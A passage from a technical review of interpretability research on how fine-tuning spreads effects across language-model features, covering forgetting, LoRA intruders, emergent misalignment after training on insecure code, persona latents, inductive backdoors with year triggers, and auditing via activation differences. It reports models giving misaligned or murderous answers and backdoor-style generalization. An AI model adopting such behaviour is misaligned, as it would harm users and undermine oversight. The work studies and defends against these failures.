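Earlier layers gained capacity as the model learned more tasks, and their features became longer, so the loss in the final layer didn't reflect the network as a whole. When the researchers repeated the experiment with one classifier for all ten classes, the features faded less sharply, but overlap seemed to matter more. This setup is closer to a language model's shared output.

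### Repeated edits to a language model

Overlap has a more direct effect in knowledge editing, which changes a fact in a language model by calculating a small change to its weights. In the simplest case, a weight matrix receives a vector k that represents the subject of the fact, and the edit changes its output by v. Adding the matrix vkᵀ/(k·k) does this exactly. But for another subject k′, the output changes by

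v (k·k′) / (k·k)

If the two vectors have the same length, the unintended change is v times their cosine. For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the unintended change is typically about 1/64 of the intended change. After 1,000 unrelated edits of similar size, the errors add up to about half the size of one edit.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, showed mathematically that repeated edits interfere with both a model's original knowledge and its earlier edits, to a degree that depends on how much the stored facts overlap. The overlaps they measured in real language models were centred on zero with heavy tails, so most pairs of facts barely overlap but a few overlap strongly. They conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason repeated editing fails, and suggest trying larger models with sparser architectures.

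This is good evidence that overlap can cause spillover in language models, but these edits don't closely resemble fine-tuning. An edit applies a calculated change, while fine-tuning repeatedly measures the model's prediction errors and can correct any interference that increases them on the training data. The vectors here also represent whole facts or subjects, each of which may combine many features.

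### Intruder dimensions in LoRA

LoRA can add unusually strong new directions to a weight matrix. A singular value decomposition breaks a matrix into pairs of input and output directions, called singular vectors, each pair with a singular value that gives the strength of the connection. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compares these directions before and after training. It defines an intruder dimension as a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix whose cosine similarity with every singular vector of the original matrix is below a chosen threshold.

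They found intruders among the ten strongest directions of matrices trained with LoRA, including in Llama 2 7B at ranks up to at least 256. They almost never found intruders after full fine-tuning, which made small adjustments to existing directions. At rank 2,048, LoRA had no intruders and looked much like full fine-tuning.

The original output directions span the whole space, so an intruder is a blend of them and doesn't occupy unused space. An equal blend of 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 1/64 with each. The intruder is a new combination with a strong connection, and its output can overlap with many existing features.

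Shrinking the intruders' singular values after training greatly improved the model's predictions on text like its original training data, with only a small loss on the new task. Intruders therefore cause some of LoRA's forgetting. The rest of the weights stayed the same, and weakening the intruders could not have restored features that training had erased, so the result also suggests that much of the old ability was still there and that a strong new signal was interfering with it.

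But intruders can't explain forgetting in general. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that full fine-tuning usually causes more forgetting than LoRA, even though it produces almost no intruders. Counting intruders is also a crude measure. *VeFA* (2025) found that a moderate number of intruders in a layer can account for much of the adapter's total change, while a large number can account for little of it.

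Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, calculated when intruders should appear. They multiply the adapter's output by a strength s, where s = 1 is the adapter as trained, and predict that an intruder appears in a layer at about

s* = θ / σ₁

where σ₁ is the singular value of the adapter's strongest component and θ is a critical strength calculated from the original matrix's singular values. The formula assumes that the adapter's directions are random relative to the original ones. Real intruders usually appeared at somewhat lower strengths, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5.

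Across 18 adapters, the prediction was within a factor of two of the measured threshold in 82 percent of layers, but giving every layer its adapter's median threshold would do about as well. The formula is more useful for identifying which layers of a trained adapter contain intruders. Given one layer with an intruder and one without, it ranked them correctly 89 percent of the time on average.

The thresholds also predicted forgetting. Xie and Alanwar measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles; lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. For a Llama adapter trained on mathematics with a median threshold of 1.74, perplexity was 7.2 at the trained strength, 13.7 at twice that strength and 15,562 at four times. For a Qwen adapter with a median threshold of 3.80, it rose only from 6.7 to 7.8 over the same range. Across 16 adapters, the strength at which perplexity reached 1.5 times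 its original value had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the median threshold.

Larger updates could cause both intruders and forgetting, so the researchers compared updates of equal size. Forgetting was up to 240 times greater in layers that the formula placed above the threshold than in those below it. Concentrating a change in a few strong directions therefore causes more forgetting than spreading it out. This fits the idea that a strong new signal interferes with many features at once, but it doesn't show which features are affected or whether any move.

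Rank alone predicts this damage poorly. In experiments from *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), forgetting was nearly the same at ranks from 1 to 32 when different tasks changed the weights along nearly perpendicular directions. The gradients were concentrated in about one direction at every rank. On real benchmarks, forgetting varied with rank by 10 to 19 percent.

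### Do features merge during narrow fine-tuning?

*Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the most direct argument that fine-tuning rearranges a language model's features. Two features that often occur separately in ordinary text, and that the model therefore needs to tell apart, may almost always occur together in a narrow training set. The theory predicts that the model will then merge them into one direction, as correlated features merge in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks when space is limited.

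Suppose features a and b have length 1 and are at right angles. Merging leaves only the direction u = (a + b)/√2. If a later input contains only a, what survives is its component along u:

(a·u) u = (a + b)/2

Half of a is missing, and a false b has appeared at half strength. Chen and colleagues argue that errors like these push the final activation across the boundary between one predicted token and another, which damages performance on general tasks.

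The merging step is uncertain. In the derivation, merging helps because it frees a direction, which reduces interference with other features. But the derivation weights that interference by how often the other features occur, and features unrelated to a narrow task rarely occur in its training data, so merging could lower the loss only slightly. The derivation also assumes a loss that rewards reconstructing features, which a language model's loss does not.

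Chen and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-7B by counting boundary crossings. At each position in a set of general benchmarks, they compared the correct token's score with those of competing tokens. They counted a new crossing when the correct token was ahead before fine-tuning and behind afterwards. Training on GSM8K school mathematics problems and some general data produced 2.3 million new crossings. Adding a loss that limits changes in the gaps between scores reduced this to 1.5 million, and average accuracy on the general benchmarks rose from 66.8 to 68.3 percent.

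The added loss seems useful, but it would reduce crossings whatever caused them, so its success doesn't show that any features merged. The counts also don't add up. The original model had 18.6 million crossings, and ordinary training added 2.3 million and removed 5.7 million. That should leave about 15 million, but the paper lists 4.4 million.

### Has anyone shown crowding in a large model?

Other studies of forgetting in language models mostly measure whole layers or weights. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Lundstrom-Imanov, 2026) reports results for ten open models trained on coding, then mathematics, then medical questions. Their coding accuracy fell by 34 to 47 percentage points. In the middle layers, activations before and after training had a similarity of 0.41 to 0.61, where 1 means the same overall geometry.

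These figures should be treated with caution, partly because the paper also reports fine-tuning results for closed models such as Claude Fable 5, whose weights are not public. The similarity measure also can't identify the cause of forgetting. It doesn't change if the whole space rotates, which would leave every feature's capacity intact but could misalign every reader. In Masip and colleagues' toy model, it stayed high when longer features reduced accuracy on the old tasks by 21 percent. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) has a similar limit, because it tracks how activations shift along a few main directions while a model learns a second task, but not how separate features change.

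Restricting which weights can change reduces forgetting. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) used models with memory layers, which update only a small part of their weights for each input. After the models learned new facts, their score on an existing question-answering test fell by 89 percent with full fine-tuning, 71 percent with LoRA and 11 percent with sparse memory updates. The models learned the new facts equally well with all three methods, so the new knowledge didn't have to displace the old, at least in this design. But changing fewer shared weights could protect the readers as well as the features, so the experiment doesn't distinguish crowding from misalignment as the cause of forgetting.

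Methods that work on SAE latents could come closer to separating the causes of forgetting. *SAE-FD* (2026) and *From Weights to Features* (2026) use latents to limit forgetting in language models, and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) pursues a related idea. If stabilising particular latents preserves an ability, those latents probably matter to it. But the latents could still have changed for reasons other than a lack of room, such as a conflict between tasks.

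Researchers have demonstrated displacement by crowding in toy networks, where they know every feature and can vary the number of dimensions, but none of these studies shows it in a large language model. In large models, the evidence is stronger for interference, in which an edit or adapter disturbs the reading of features that may not have moved. To demonstrate crowding, an experiment would have to show that the features losing capacity are neighbours of a newly added direction, and that the same training does less damage in an otherwise similar model with more dimensions. Restoring the old feature vectors should then bring back the lost ability, while adjusting only the components that read them should not.

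## Why does training one feature strengthen others?

Overlap between features can strengthen a feature as well as damage it. Training that pushes a model's activations along one direction also strengthens every feature that partly shares that direction, even features unrelated to the training data. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, use this to explain emergent misalignment. They argue that features for insecure code lie close to features for toxic language, so training a model to write insecure code also makes it more harmful.

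### A push along one direction

Suppose training adds a push of size a along a direction d of length 1, so that the activation h becomes h + ad. The reading of feature j, whose direction is wⱼ, then changes by

Δfⱼ = wⱼ·(h + ad) − wⱼ·h = a (wⱼ·d)

If wⱼ also has length 1 and its cosine with d is 0.2, a push of size 2 raises feature j by 0.4. If the cosine is −0.2, the same push lowers it by 0.4.

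This is the same calculation that showed how a small adapter can shift thousands of readings at once. Minegishi and colleagues also assume that fine-tuning on insecure code pushes activations along the direction of an insecure-code feature, and they predict that this direction overlaps unusually strongly with toxic features. They call the resulting side effect gradient spillover.

### How close are the toxic features?

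To measure the overlap, Minegishi and colleagues used published SAEs to list features for insecure code, secure code and toxic text. They showed each model a piece of code, followed by a request to classify it as insecure or secure. The insecure-code features were the 100 latents whose activation at the last token best predicted the label "insecure", and they chose the secure-code features in the same way. The toxic features were the 100 latents that best separated texts with toxicity scores of at least 0.9 from texts with scores of at most 0.1. The researchers then found the highest cosine between features on two lists and averaged these maximum values.

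In Gemma-2 2B, the average was 0.209 between insecure-code and toxic features and 0.047 between secure-code and toxic features. By the formula above, a push of size 1 along a typical insecure-code feature would raise the closest toxic feature by about 0.21, compared with 0.05 for secure code. In this model's 2,304 dimensions, the best of 100 random directions also has a cosine of about 0.05 with any given direction, so only the insecure-code features are closer to toxic features than random directions would be.

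The higher figure could simply come from latents that appear on both lists, though. A latent has a cosine of 1 with itself, and the paper does not mention removing duplicates. If about 17 of the 100 insecure-code latents were also on the toxic list, they would raise the average from 0.05 to 0.21 by themselves. Such overlap is possible because the researchers read the latents just after asking for a verdict, when a latent for "this is bad" might be active for both insecure code and toxic text. But the insecure-code latents they describe mostly concern file access, user permissions and similar programming matters.

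Minegishi and colleagues then fine-tuned five models on each kind of code with rank-32 LoRA. They asked each model eight open questions, such as what it would wish for, and had GPT-4o grade the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent and scored below 30 out of 100 for agreement with human values. None of the original models gave a misaligned answer.

| Model | Secure code: cosine with toxic features | Insecure code: cosine with toxic features | Misaligned answers after secure code | Misaligned answers after insecure code |
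|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.047 | 0.209 | 56 | 97 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.044 | 0.173 | 16 | 63 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.051 | 0.139 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.045 | 0.303 | 11 | 35 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.076 | 0.168 | 11 | 81 |

In every model, insecure code has the higher cosine and causes more misalignment. Within the Gemma family, misalignment also falls as the cosine falls, but three models would come out in the predicted order one time in six by chance. The other two models don't fit. Llama has the highest cosine but only 35 misaligned answers, while gpt-oss has a lower cosine than two of the Gemma models but 81 misaligned answers. The rank correlation across all five models is 0.3, which means very little with so few points. The comparison may also not be a fair test of the theory, because each family's SAEs came from a different developer and had a different number of latents.

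Comparing datasets within one model avoids that problem. In Gemma-2 2B, insecure code had a cosine of 0.209 with toxic features and led to 97 misaligned answers; bad health advice had 0.254 and 297; bad career advice had 0.270 and 419; and bad legal advice had 0.280 and 347. The datasets rank in nearly the same order on both measures, but misalignment rises about fourfold while the cosine rises by a third, so something else must make advice more harmful than code. The bad-advice results also break the pattern in the Gemma family, because the 9B model gave more misaligned answers than the 2B model for all three kinds of advice (546 against 297 for health).

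The 56 misaligned answers after secure code may be the hardest result for the theory to explain. The cosine for secure code is at chance level, yet Gemma-2 2B gave more than half as many misaligned answers as it did after insecure code. In a model this small, fine-tuning on any code may damage behaviour for reasons unrelated to toxic features. The count also depends on how the answers are scored. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that misalignment rates for the same answers change substantially with the judge or threshold used, and that such scores don't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

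### Layers, training and filtering

Minegishi and colleagues compared layers in three models. At nearly every layer, features from harmful data had higher cosine similarity with toxic features, and the similarity was highest in the early layers.

They also tracked Gemma-2 2B during fine-tuning on insecure code. At each checkpoint they measured how closely its activations on the eight questions matched the insecure-code, secure-code and toxic features. The match with insecure-code features rose quickly in the first steps and the match with toxic features rose too, while the match with secure-code features stayed flat or fell. The number of misaligned answers grew over the same period. Spillover would produce this pattern, but so would training that strengthened the toxic features directly.

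The researchers mixed secure and insecure examples and tested the effect of removing the half whose activations were closest to the toxic features. Gemma-2 2B gave 87 misaligned answers after training on the full mixture and 57 after training on the remaining half. Removing a random half gave 84, and removing the examples that a language model judged most dangerous gave 59. In the 9B model, the count fell from 62 to 27 when the examples closest to the toxic features were removed, and to 53 with random removal.

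The filter clearly does better than chance, but a difference of two answers from the language-model judge is too small to matter. The judge also had an odd task. It was told to count violence, hate, sexual content or criminal planning as dangerous, and to ignore code that was merely buggy or badly written. More importantly, the paper doesn't report how many of the removed examples were insecure. Training on secure code alone gave 56 misaligned answers, almost the same as the 57 after filtering, so the filter may work simply by recognising insecure code. That would make it useful, but its success would do little to explain why insecure code causes harm.

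### Crowding or shared meaning?

Two features can have a high cosine because they are related, or because the space is too crowded to place them further apart. Minegishi and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, suggesting that online discussions of insecure code often contain hostile or unsafe language, so the features occur together and end up close together. This resembles "December" and "Christmas" in the Wikipedia experiment by Prieto and colleagues, where the overlap was useful evidence rather than a side effect of crowding.

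The Gemma models give slight evidence of crowding. Accidental overlaps should be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of dimensions. Scaling the 2B model's cosine of 0.209 by this rule gives 0.168 for the 9B model and 0.148 for the 27B model, close to the measured 0.173 and 0.139. However, Llama has more dimensions than the 9B model but a higher cosine, 0.303. The cosines for insecure code are also far higher than random packing would produce, so crowding can't be the whole explanation.

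Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They have not tested whether moving the toxic features closer to or further from the insecure-code features changes misalignment. SONI, the noise-based method that turns a chosen feature's neighbours away from it, could in principle be used to test this, but so far it has worked only in toy networks.

### From activations to weights

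The derivation moves an activation directly, but fine-tuning moves weights, and a change in weights affects different inputs by different amounts. Take a layer that computes h = Mx, and suppose that one gradient step on a training input x changes its activation by ad. As in knowledge editing, the effect on another input x′ depends on its overlap with x, so the reading of feature j changes by

a × (x·x′)/(x·x) × (wⱼ·d)

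The change in the toxic feature therefore depends on the overlap between the inputs as well as the overlap between the features. If x·x′ is 0.3 times x·x and the features have a cosine of 0.209, a push of size 1 on the training example raises the toxic feature by about 0.06 on the other input. If x and x′ are at right angles, the toxic feature doesn't change on x′, however close it is to the insecure-code feature.

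The way the weights change also matters. Drake and Eberstadt found far more misalignment when they fine-tuned the same model at LoRA rank 1 than at rank 64. Feature overlap alone can't explain this difference, because the overlap before fine-tuning was the same in both cases.

Evidence from language models supports a role for input overlap. Zhang and colleagues compared activations on training prompts and evaluation prompts before any narrow fine-tuning. The more the two sets of activations overlapped at the last prompt token, the more similarly fine-tuning later shifted them. The original activations on evaluation prompts also predicted 20 to 50 percent of the variation in how harmless the answers were after fine-tuning.

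An intervention in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) supports the same idea. The researchers trained models to show a behaviour, such as mentioning goblins, under one system prompt. They measured how narrow the behaviour stayed by subtracting its average rate under other prompts from its rate under the training prompt. Across 15 training prompts and four behaviours, a behaviour stayed narrower when the activations under its training prompt were further from those under the model's default prompt. The average correlation between distance and narrowness was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

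Zhao and colleagues then reduced this distance from 0.022 to 0.001 by training a model to respond to ordinary web text under a "playful" prompt as it would under the default prompt. When they later taught the model new behaviours under the playful prompt, narrowness fell from 62 to 51 percentage points for goblins, from 26 to 6 for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and from 19 to zero for cheating on coding tests. Some of this drop came from the extra training itself. In a control that barely changed the distance, narrowness for sycophancy still fell to 17, though for cheating it rose to 26. The experiment is good evidence that what a model learns in one context carries over to similar contexts, but it changed the distance between contexts, not between features.

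### When an edit has to spill over

*Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues) extends this reasoning from one layer to every weight in a network and proves that some spillover is unavoidable under certain conditions. The paper defines spillover as half the average squared change in a model's outputs on a set of inputs that fine-tuning was not meant to affect.

For each input x, the Jacobian Jₓ gives how much the model's output changes when each weight changes slightly. If fine-tuning moves the weights by a small amount Δ, the output on x changes by about JₓΔ. The tangent space of the fine-tuning data contains every linear combination of the Jacobians for the fine-tuning examples. Gradient descent builds its updates from those Jacobians, so Δ lies almost entirely within this space as long as the weights stay close to their starting point.

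The next step is to ask how strongly movements in this space affect the other inputs. Averaging over those inputs gives the matrix

K = average of JₓᵀJₓ

For any movement v, the product vᵀKv is the average squared change in the outputs. The tangent-space overlap γ measures the smallest such effect:

γ² = the minimum of vᵀKv / ‖v‖² over all nonzero v in the fine-tuning tangent space

If γ is above zero, no movement available to fine-tuning leaves all the other outputs unchanged.

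In a linear model, where the output is θ·x for a vector of weights θ, the proof takes only a few steps. The Jacobian of an input is the input itself, so gradient descent adds multiples of the fine-tuning inputs to θ. Let r be the list of changes that fine-tuning must make to the outputs on its own examples, and let σ be the largest change in that list that a weight movement of length 1 can cause. To make the required changes, the movement must satisfy

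‖Δ‖ ≥ ‖r‖ / σ

Because Δ lies in the tangent space, the definition of γ gives

spillover = ½ ΔᵀKΔ ≥ ½ γ²‖Δ‖² ≥ ½ (γ‖r‖ / σ)²

The printed version omits the factor of ½, but this doesn't affect the argument. For nonlinear models, Awasthi and colleagues show that the Jacobians change little if the required edit is small enough. The part of Δ outside the original tangent space and the error from treating the model as linear then both grow with the square of the edit's size. Both are small compared with the main effect, so a similar bound holds with a different constant.

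### Why small changes and distant inputs don't help

A small change to the weights can affect other behaviour, as a two-weight linear model shows. Suppose we want to raise the output on the input (1, 0) by 1. Gradient descent adds (1, 0) to the weights, which also raises the output on the input (1, 1) by 1. Adding (1, −1) instead would leave the output on (1, 1) unchanged, but this change is 41 percent longer, so a penalty on the size of the weight change would favour the first edit. Tilted readers involve the same trade-off, since they avoid near-misses but need larger weights. Ed and Anna also usually needed larger weights to confine bad advice to medicine.

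Awasthi and colleagues tested this by training small networks on two groups of inputs, A and B. They then changed the correct answers for a few examples from A, fine-tuned the networks on those examples and measured how much the outputs on B changed. Adding a penalty for moving the weights away from their original values made them move much less, but the outputs on B still changed a lot when the two groups overlapped strongly.

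*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in language models. The researchers fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice in one field and measured the rate of unsafe answers there and in other fields. They then transformed the rates to stretch out values near 0 and 100 percent. For each pair of fields, the results from many training runs fell roughly on a straight line, and a steeper line means more of the unsafe behaviour transfers. Changing the LoRA rank or the weight decay altered the slope by at most 0.13 in Qwen2.5-14B. These settings mostly changed how well the model learned the unsafe behaviour in both fields together.

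The choice of which layers to train had more effect. For transfer from medical to do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. This fits the finding by Minegishi and colleagues that harmful and toxic features are closest in early layers. Another, simpler explanation is that a change in an early layer passes through more later layers that can spread it. Sycophancy transferred almost completely in both cases.

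The distance between inputs predicts spillover no better than the size of the weight change does. In the two-weight model, the edit to (1, 0) doesn't affect the output on (0, 1), which is 1.4 away, but it changes the output on (10, 0), which is 9 away, by 10. When Awasthi and colleagues gave group B the same mean as A and a larger spread, its inputs moved further from the fine-tuning data and the spillover increased.

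This result is partly a consequence of using a linear model, in which larger inputs cause larger output changes. It rules out ordinary distance as a measure of safety, but not every measure of similarity between inputs. Overlap between the inputs predicted spillover well in another experiment, where the inputs of each group lay near a six-dimensional subspace and the researchers varied how many of the six directions the groups shared. As the number of shared directions rose from zero to six, average spillover grew from 0.003 to 0.156 in the linear model and from 0.006 to 0.149 in a small attention network.

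### Does the theorem apply to language models?

The bound gets weaker as fine-tuning data grows, because each new example can add directions to the tangent space and γ depends on whichever direction affects the other inputs least. Suppose every input in the evaluation set is a multiple of (1, 0). Fine-tuning on (1, 0) alone gives a positive overlap. Adding the fine-tuning example (0, 1) adds that direction to the tangent space, and moving along it changes none of the evaluation outputs. The overlap drops to zero and the theorem guarantees nothing, even though the edit to (1, 0) spills over exactly as before.

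The theorem assumes that the fine-tuning examples contain far fewer output values than the model has weights, which may not hold in emergent misalignment experiments. The usual insecure-code dataset has 6,000 examples. If each has 100 tokens to predict and the model scores 100,000 possible tokens for each prediction, there are 60 billion output values, more than the number of weights in a 32-billion-parameter model. The theorem also uses squared error instead of the usual language-model loss, and it shows that some outputs change but not that they become harmful. Awasthi and colleagues present it as a plausible explanation that still needs testing on real language models.

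Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a test in *Follow the Gradient*. They collected harmful answers that models fine-tuned on insecure code gave to questions unrelated to code. They then computed how training on each answer would change the model's weights, and compared this with the changes from 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. In Mistral, the change from a randomly chosen insecure example was more aligned with the changes from the harmful answers than the change from a randomly chosen secure example 86.5 percent of the time. In Qwen, the figure was 60.4 percent, where 50 percent would mean no relation.

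These results support the idea that insecure code and harmful answers push the weights in similar directions. But the theorem concerns the weights before training, and Reddy and colleagues computed these figures in models that had already become misaligned, so fine-tuning may have created the similarity.

They also used the method to filter Tulu 3, a general instruction dataset of about 939,000 examples. They removed the 20 percent most aligned with unsafe answers and trained models on the rest. The success rate of GCG, an automated method for finding text that breaks a model's safeguards, fell by up to 22 percent. Filtering with a language-model judge worked less well. Changing the data gives better evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't show whether the weight changes overlap because the features overlap.

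### Side effect or useful shortcut?

In the spillover account, the toxic feature gets stronger because of its position, not because it helps the model write insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) proposes that training strengthens the feature because it does help. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. A malicious character is more likely to write insecure code or give bad advice, so strengthening that character lowers the training loss. The character then influences the model's other answers.

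Researchers at OpenAI trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on a middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran 44 prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice and picked the 1,000 latents whose activity increased most. Then they steered the model with each one and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making too many answers incoherent. The strongest, which they call the toxic persona latent, activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that tell a model to play a character without restrictions. Several others concern sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona latent to the original model made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment.

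The latent's activity also rose substantially when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, while misalignment first appeared when the share was between 25 and 75 percent. Spillover and the persona account are both consistent with this, since a feature can get stronger without crossing the threshold at which it changes an answer.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models and included a control that helps to distinguish features that change during fine-tuning from features that cause misalignment. Most of the 200 latents that rose most after harmful fine-tuning had no apparent connection with alignment. The size of a latent's rise did not predict how much misalignment it caused under steering. When the researchers steered with 50 random latents from the top 200 in each of three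 models, the average misalignment rate was at most 0.2 percent, compared with 2 to 5 percent for latents they chose for their meaning. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a single latent for harmful characters produced misalignment in 62 percent of answers, compared with 35 percent after fine-tuning.

So fine-tuning strengthens many features that have little effect on misalignment, as we would expect from spillover, and a few that can cause misalignment. This pattern still doesn't explain why those few get stronger.

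In another experiment, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated each of 23 harmful latents, then fine-tuned the models on them. Training on these human-written documents strengthened the intended latent in 21 of the 23 cases but didn't reliably cause coherent misalignment. For three of the latents, the researchers lightly rewrote the documents as answers to questions, and the best result was 4.6 percent misaligned answers, with 32 percent incoherent. Training on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material produced 10.4 percent misaligned answers, with fewer than 10 percent incoherent. Vetter and colleagues suggest that misalignment may depend on linking an existing character to the assistant role, which the simple spillover formula leaves out.

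The effect of context also supports the persona account. Reddy and colleagues recount that the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment didn't see it when the insecure code came with a harmless educational purpose. The code is equally insecure either way, so if its overlap with toxic features were the only cause, the stated purpose should make little difference. Under the persona account the purpose matters, because a helpful teacher might write the same code. Spillover can still explain part of the result. A request for insecure code already makes such code more likely, so training has less to change and strengthens the overlapping features less.

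### Weird generalization

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) describes similar effects without harmful training data. According to Awasthi and colleagues, a model fine-tuned to use archaic bird names adopted a broader 19th-century persona and changed its answers to questions unrelated to birds.

In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to name Israeli dishes when the prompt gave one year, and dishes from other countries for other years. Given that year, the model also favoured Israel in answers about politics. An SAE analysis found that training had strengthened features related to Israel and Judaism, not only features for food. This fits spillover, since a push along the direction for Israeli food should also raise the reading for Israel. But the two concepts overlap because of their meanings. An Israeli dish is evidence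 that Israel is relevant, so a network with unlimited room would probably still connect them.

Inductive backdoors are harder to explain by overlap. Betley and colleagues trained a model on the kindly goals of the Terminator in the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, the year the first film came out, it adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in that film, although the training data contained neither the trigger nor those goals. Training towards kindness should, if anything, weaken features that point the opposite way. The model seems to have identified the character and used what it already knew about the films. A single overlap between two feature directions can't explain this, because the effect reverses when the year changes.

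### Blocking a feature during training

Steering shows what a feature can do in a finished model. To learn whether training needs the feature, researchers can block it while the model learns. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. They first identify a direction u, of length 1, for an unwanted concept. During fine-tuning they replace each activation h at the chosen layer with

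h − (h·u)u

This removes the component along u from both the activations and the gradient passing back to earlier layers, so pushing activations along u at that layer does not lower the training loss. The step is used only during training. In models fine-tuned on insecure code, the method cut misaligned answers about tenfold without reducing performance on the training task.

This is the strongest evidence here that emergent misalignment depends on particular directions during training, but it fits both accounts. If the unwanted feature doesn't help the model learn the training task, blocking it prevents the side effect without hurting performance on that task. If training uses the feature as a shortcut, the model has to learn another solution when the feature is blocked, and that solution might be nearly as good.

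Blocking a feature should slow learning of the narrow task only if the feature is a useful shortcut rather than a bystander. Casademunt and colleagues report that task performance didn't change when they removed certain directions, which suggests that those directions were bystanders. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) discusses two methods whose results suggest a shortcut instead. Preventive steering adds an unwanted trait's direction during training so that the weights needn't produce it, and inoculation prompting requests the trait in the system prompt for the same reason. Both made models worse at learning the narrow harmful behaviour, perhaps because the trait had been helping them learn it. This evidence isn't conclusive, because supplying a trait also changes the inputs to every later layer.

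*BLOCK-EM* (2026) selects SAE latents that can both cause and repair misalignment under steering, then blocks them during fine-tuning. This reduces emergent misalignment, but the protection is limited when training on the narrow data continues for a long time, probably because other directions can produce the same behaviour. Ed and Anna had found two nearly unrelated directions that each misalign the same model, so if one is blocked, training can still use the other.

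## Can the new behaviour be read from activations on unrelated text?

Spillover could help someone find out what a model was trained to do. If training on cake recipes strengthens cake features everywhere, the change should show up even when the model reads a news report. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that narrow fine-tuning shifted activations on the first few tokens of random web text, and that the direction of the shift usually revealed the training topic.

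### From an average difference to words

Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, needs both models but none of the fine-tuning data. Both models process the same 10,000 web texts. At the middle layer, the researchers subtract one model's activation from the other's and average the result separately at each of the first five positions j:

δ̄ⱼ = average over texts of (h_ft − h_base) at position j

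Changes that depend on the particular text mostly average out. What remains is the shift that the fine-tuned model adds whatever it is reading.

Two tools then translate this vector into words. The simpler one, the logit lens, applies the model's output matrix to the vector as if it were a final activation and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Patchscope gives the fine-tuned model a prompt in which several words are each followed by an arrow and the same word again. The prompt ends with a question mark, where the researchers replace the activation with a scaled copy of δ̄ⱼ. The model tends to continue the pattern by naming whatever the vector represents. Words from the prompt can leak into the answer, so the researchers used three prompts and kept only tokens that ranked highly with all of them.

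For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Across the models and types of fine-tuning, between 20 and 80 percent of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training topic at the most informative position. The logit lens showed the same pattern more weakly. It uses the model's output matrix, which LoRA usually leaves unchanged, so if it decodes the shift as "cake", the shift probably lies partly along a direction that the original model already used for cake.

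In the last step, the researchers added the vector back at every position while the fine-tuned model answered 20 ordinary requests. They scaled it up as far as they could while keeping the answers coherent. Asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained to prefer cats wrote about "cozy cat coffee". The finance model recommended tripling the risk. When the training data were ordinary text, steered answers resembled that text much more closely than unsteered answers did.

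### What an investigator learns from the trace

Minder and colleagues tested 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, one for each combination of five sets of facts and four models. Six had emergent misalignment, six played a guessing game while hiding a word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences.

An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had been trained to do. It received the decoded tokens, along with a steered and an unsteered answer to each request, and could ask both models a few questions. Other agents received only unsteered answers but could ask up to 50 questions. A grader scored each conclusion from 1 to 5. For the false-fact models, naming the topic earned a 2, and higher scores required specific facts.

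| Agent | Sees the trace | Questions allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | yes | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| GPT-5 | yes | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | no | 50 | 39% | 1% |
| GPT-5 chat (weaker) | yes | 0 | 94% | 39% |
| GPT-5 chat (weaker) | yes | 5 | 97% | 60% |
| GPT-5 chat (weaker) | no | 50 | 12% | 6% |

The advantage at identifying the broad topic is large for both agents. The paper's claim of a more than thirtyfold advantage on details is much less reliable. One percent of 33 models is less than one model, so the percentage presumably counts individual runs, five per model, which would make the ratio depend on one or two successes. The weaker agent ran only once per model, which may be why its scores with the trace look better than GPT-5's.

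Topics are easier to recover than details, probably because all the cake documents are about cake, but only some mention the oven temperature. The average shift in activations therefore reflects the topic much more strongly than any one claim.

### Why a constant shift is a cheap solution

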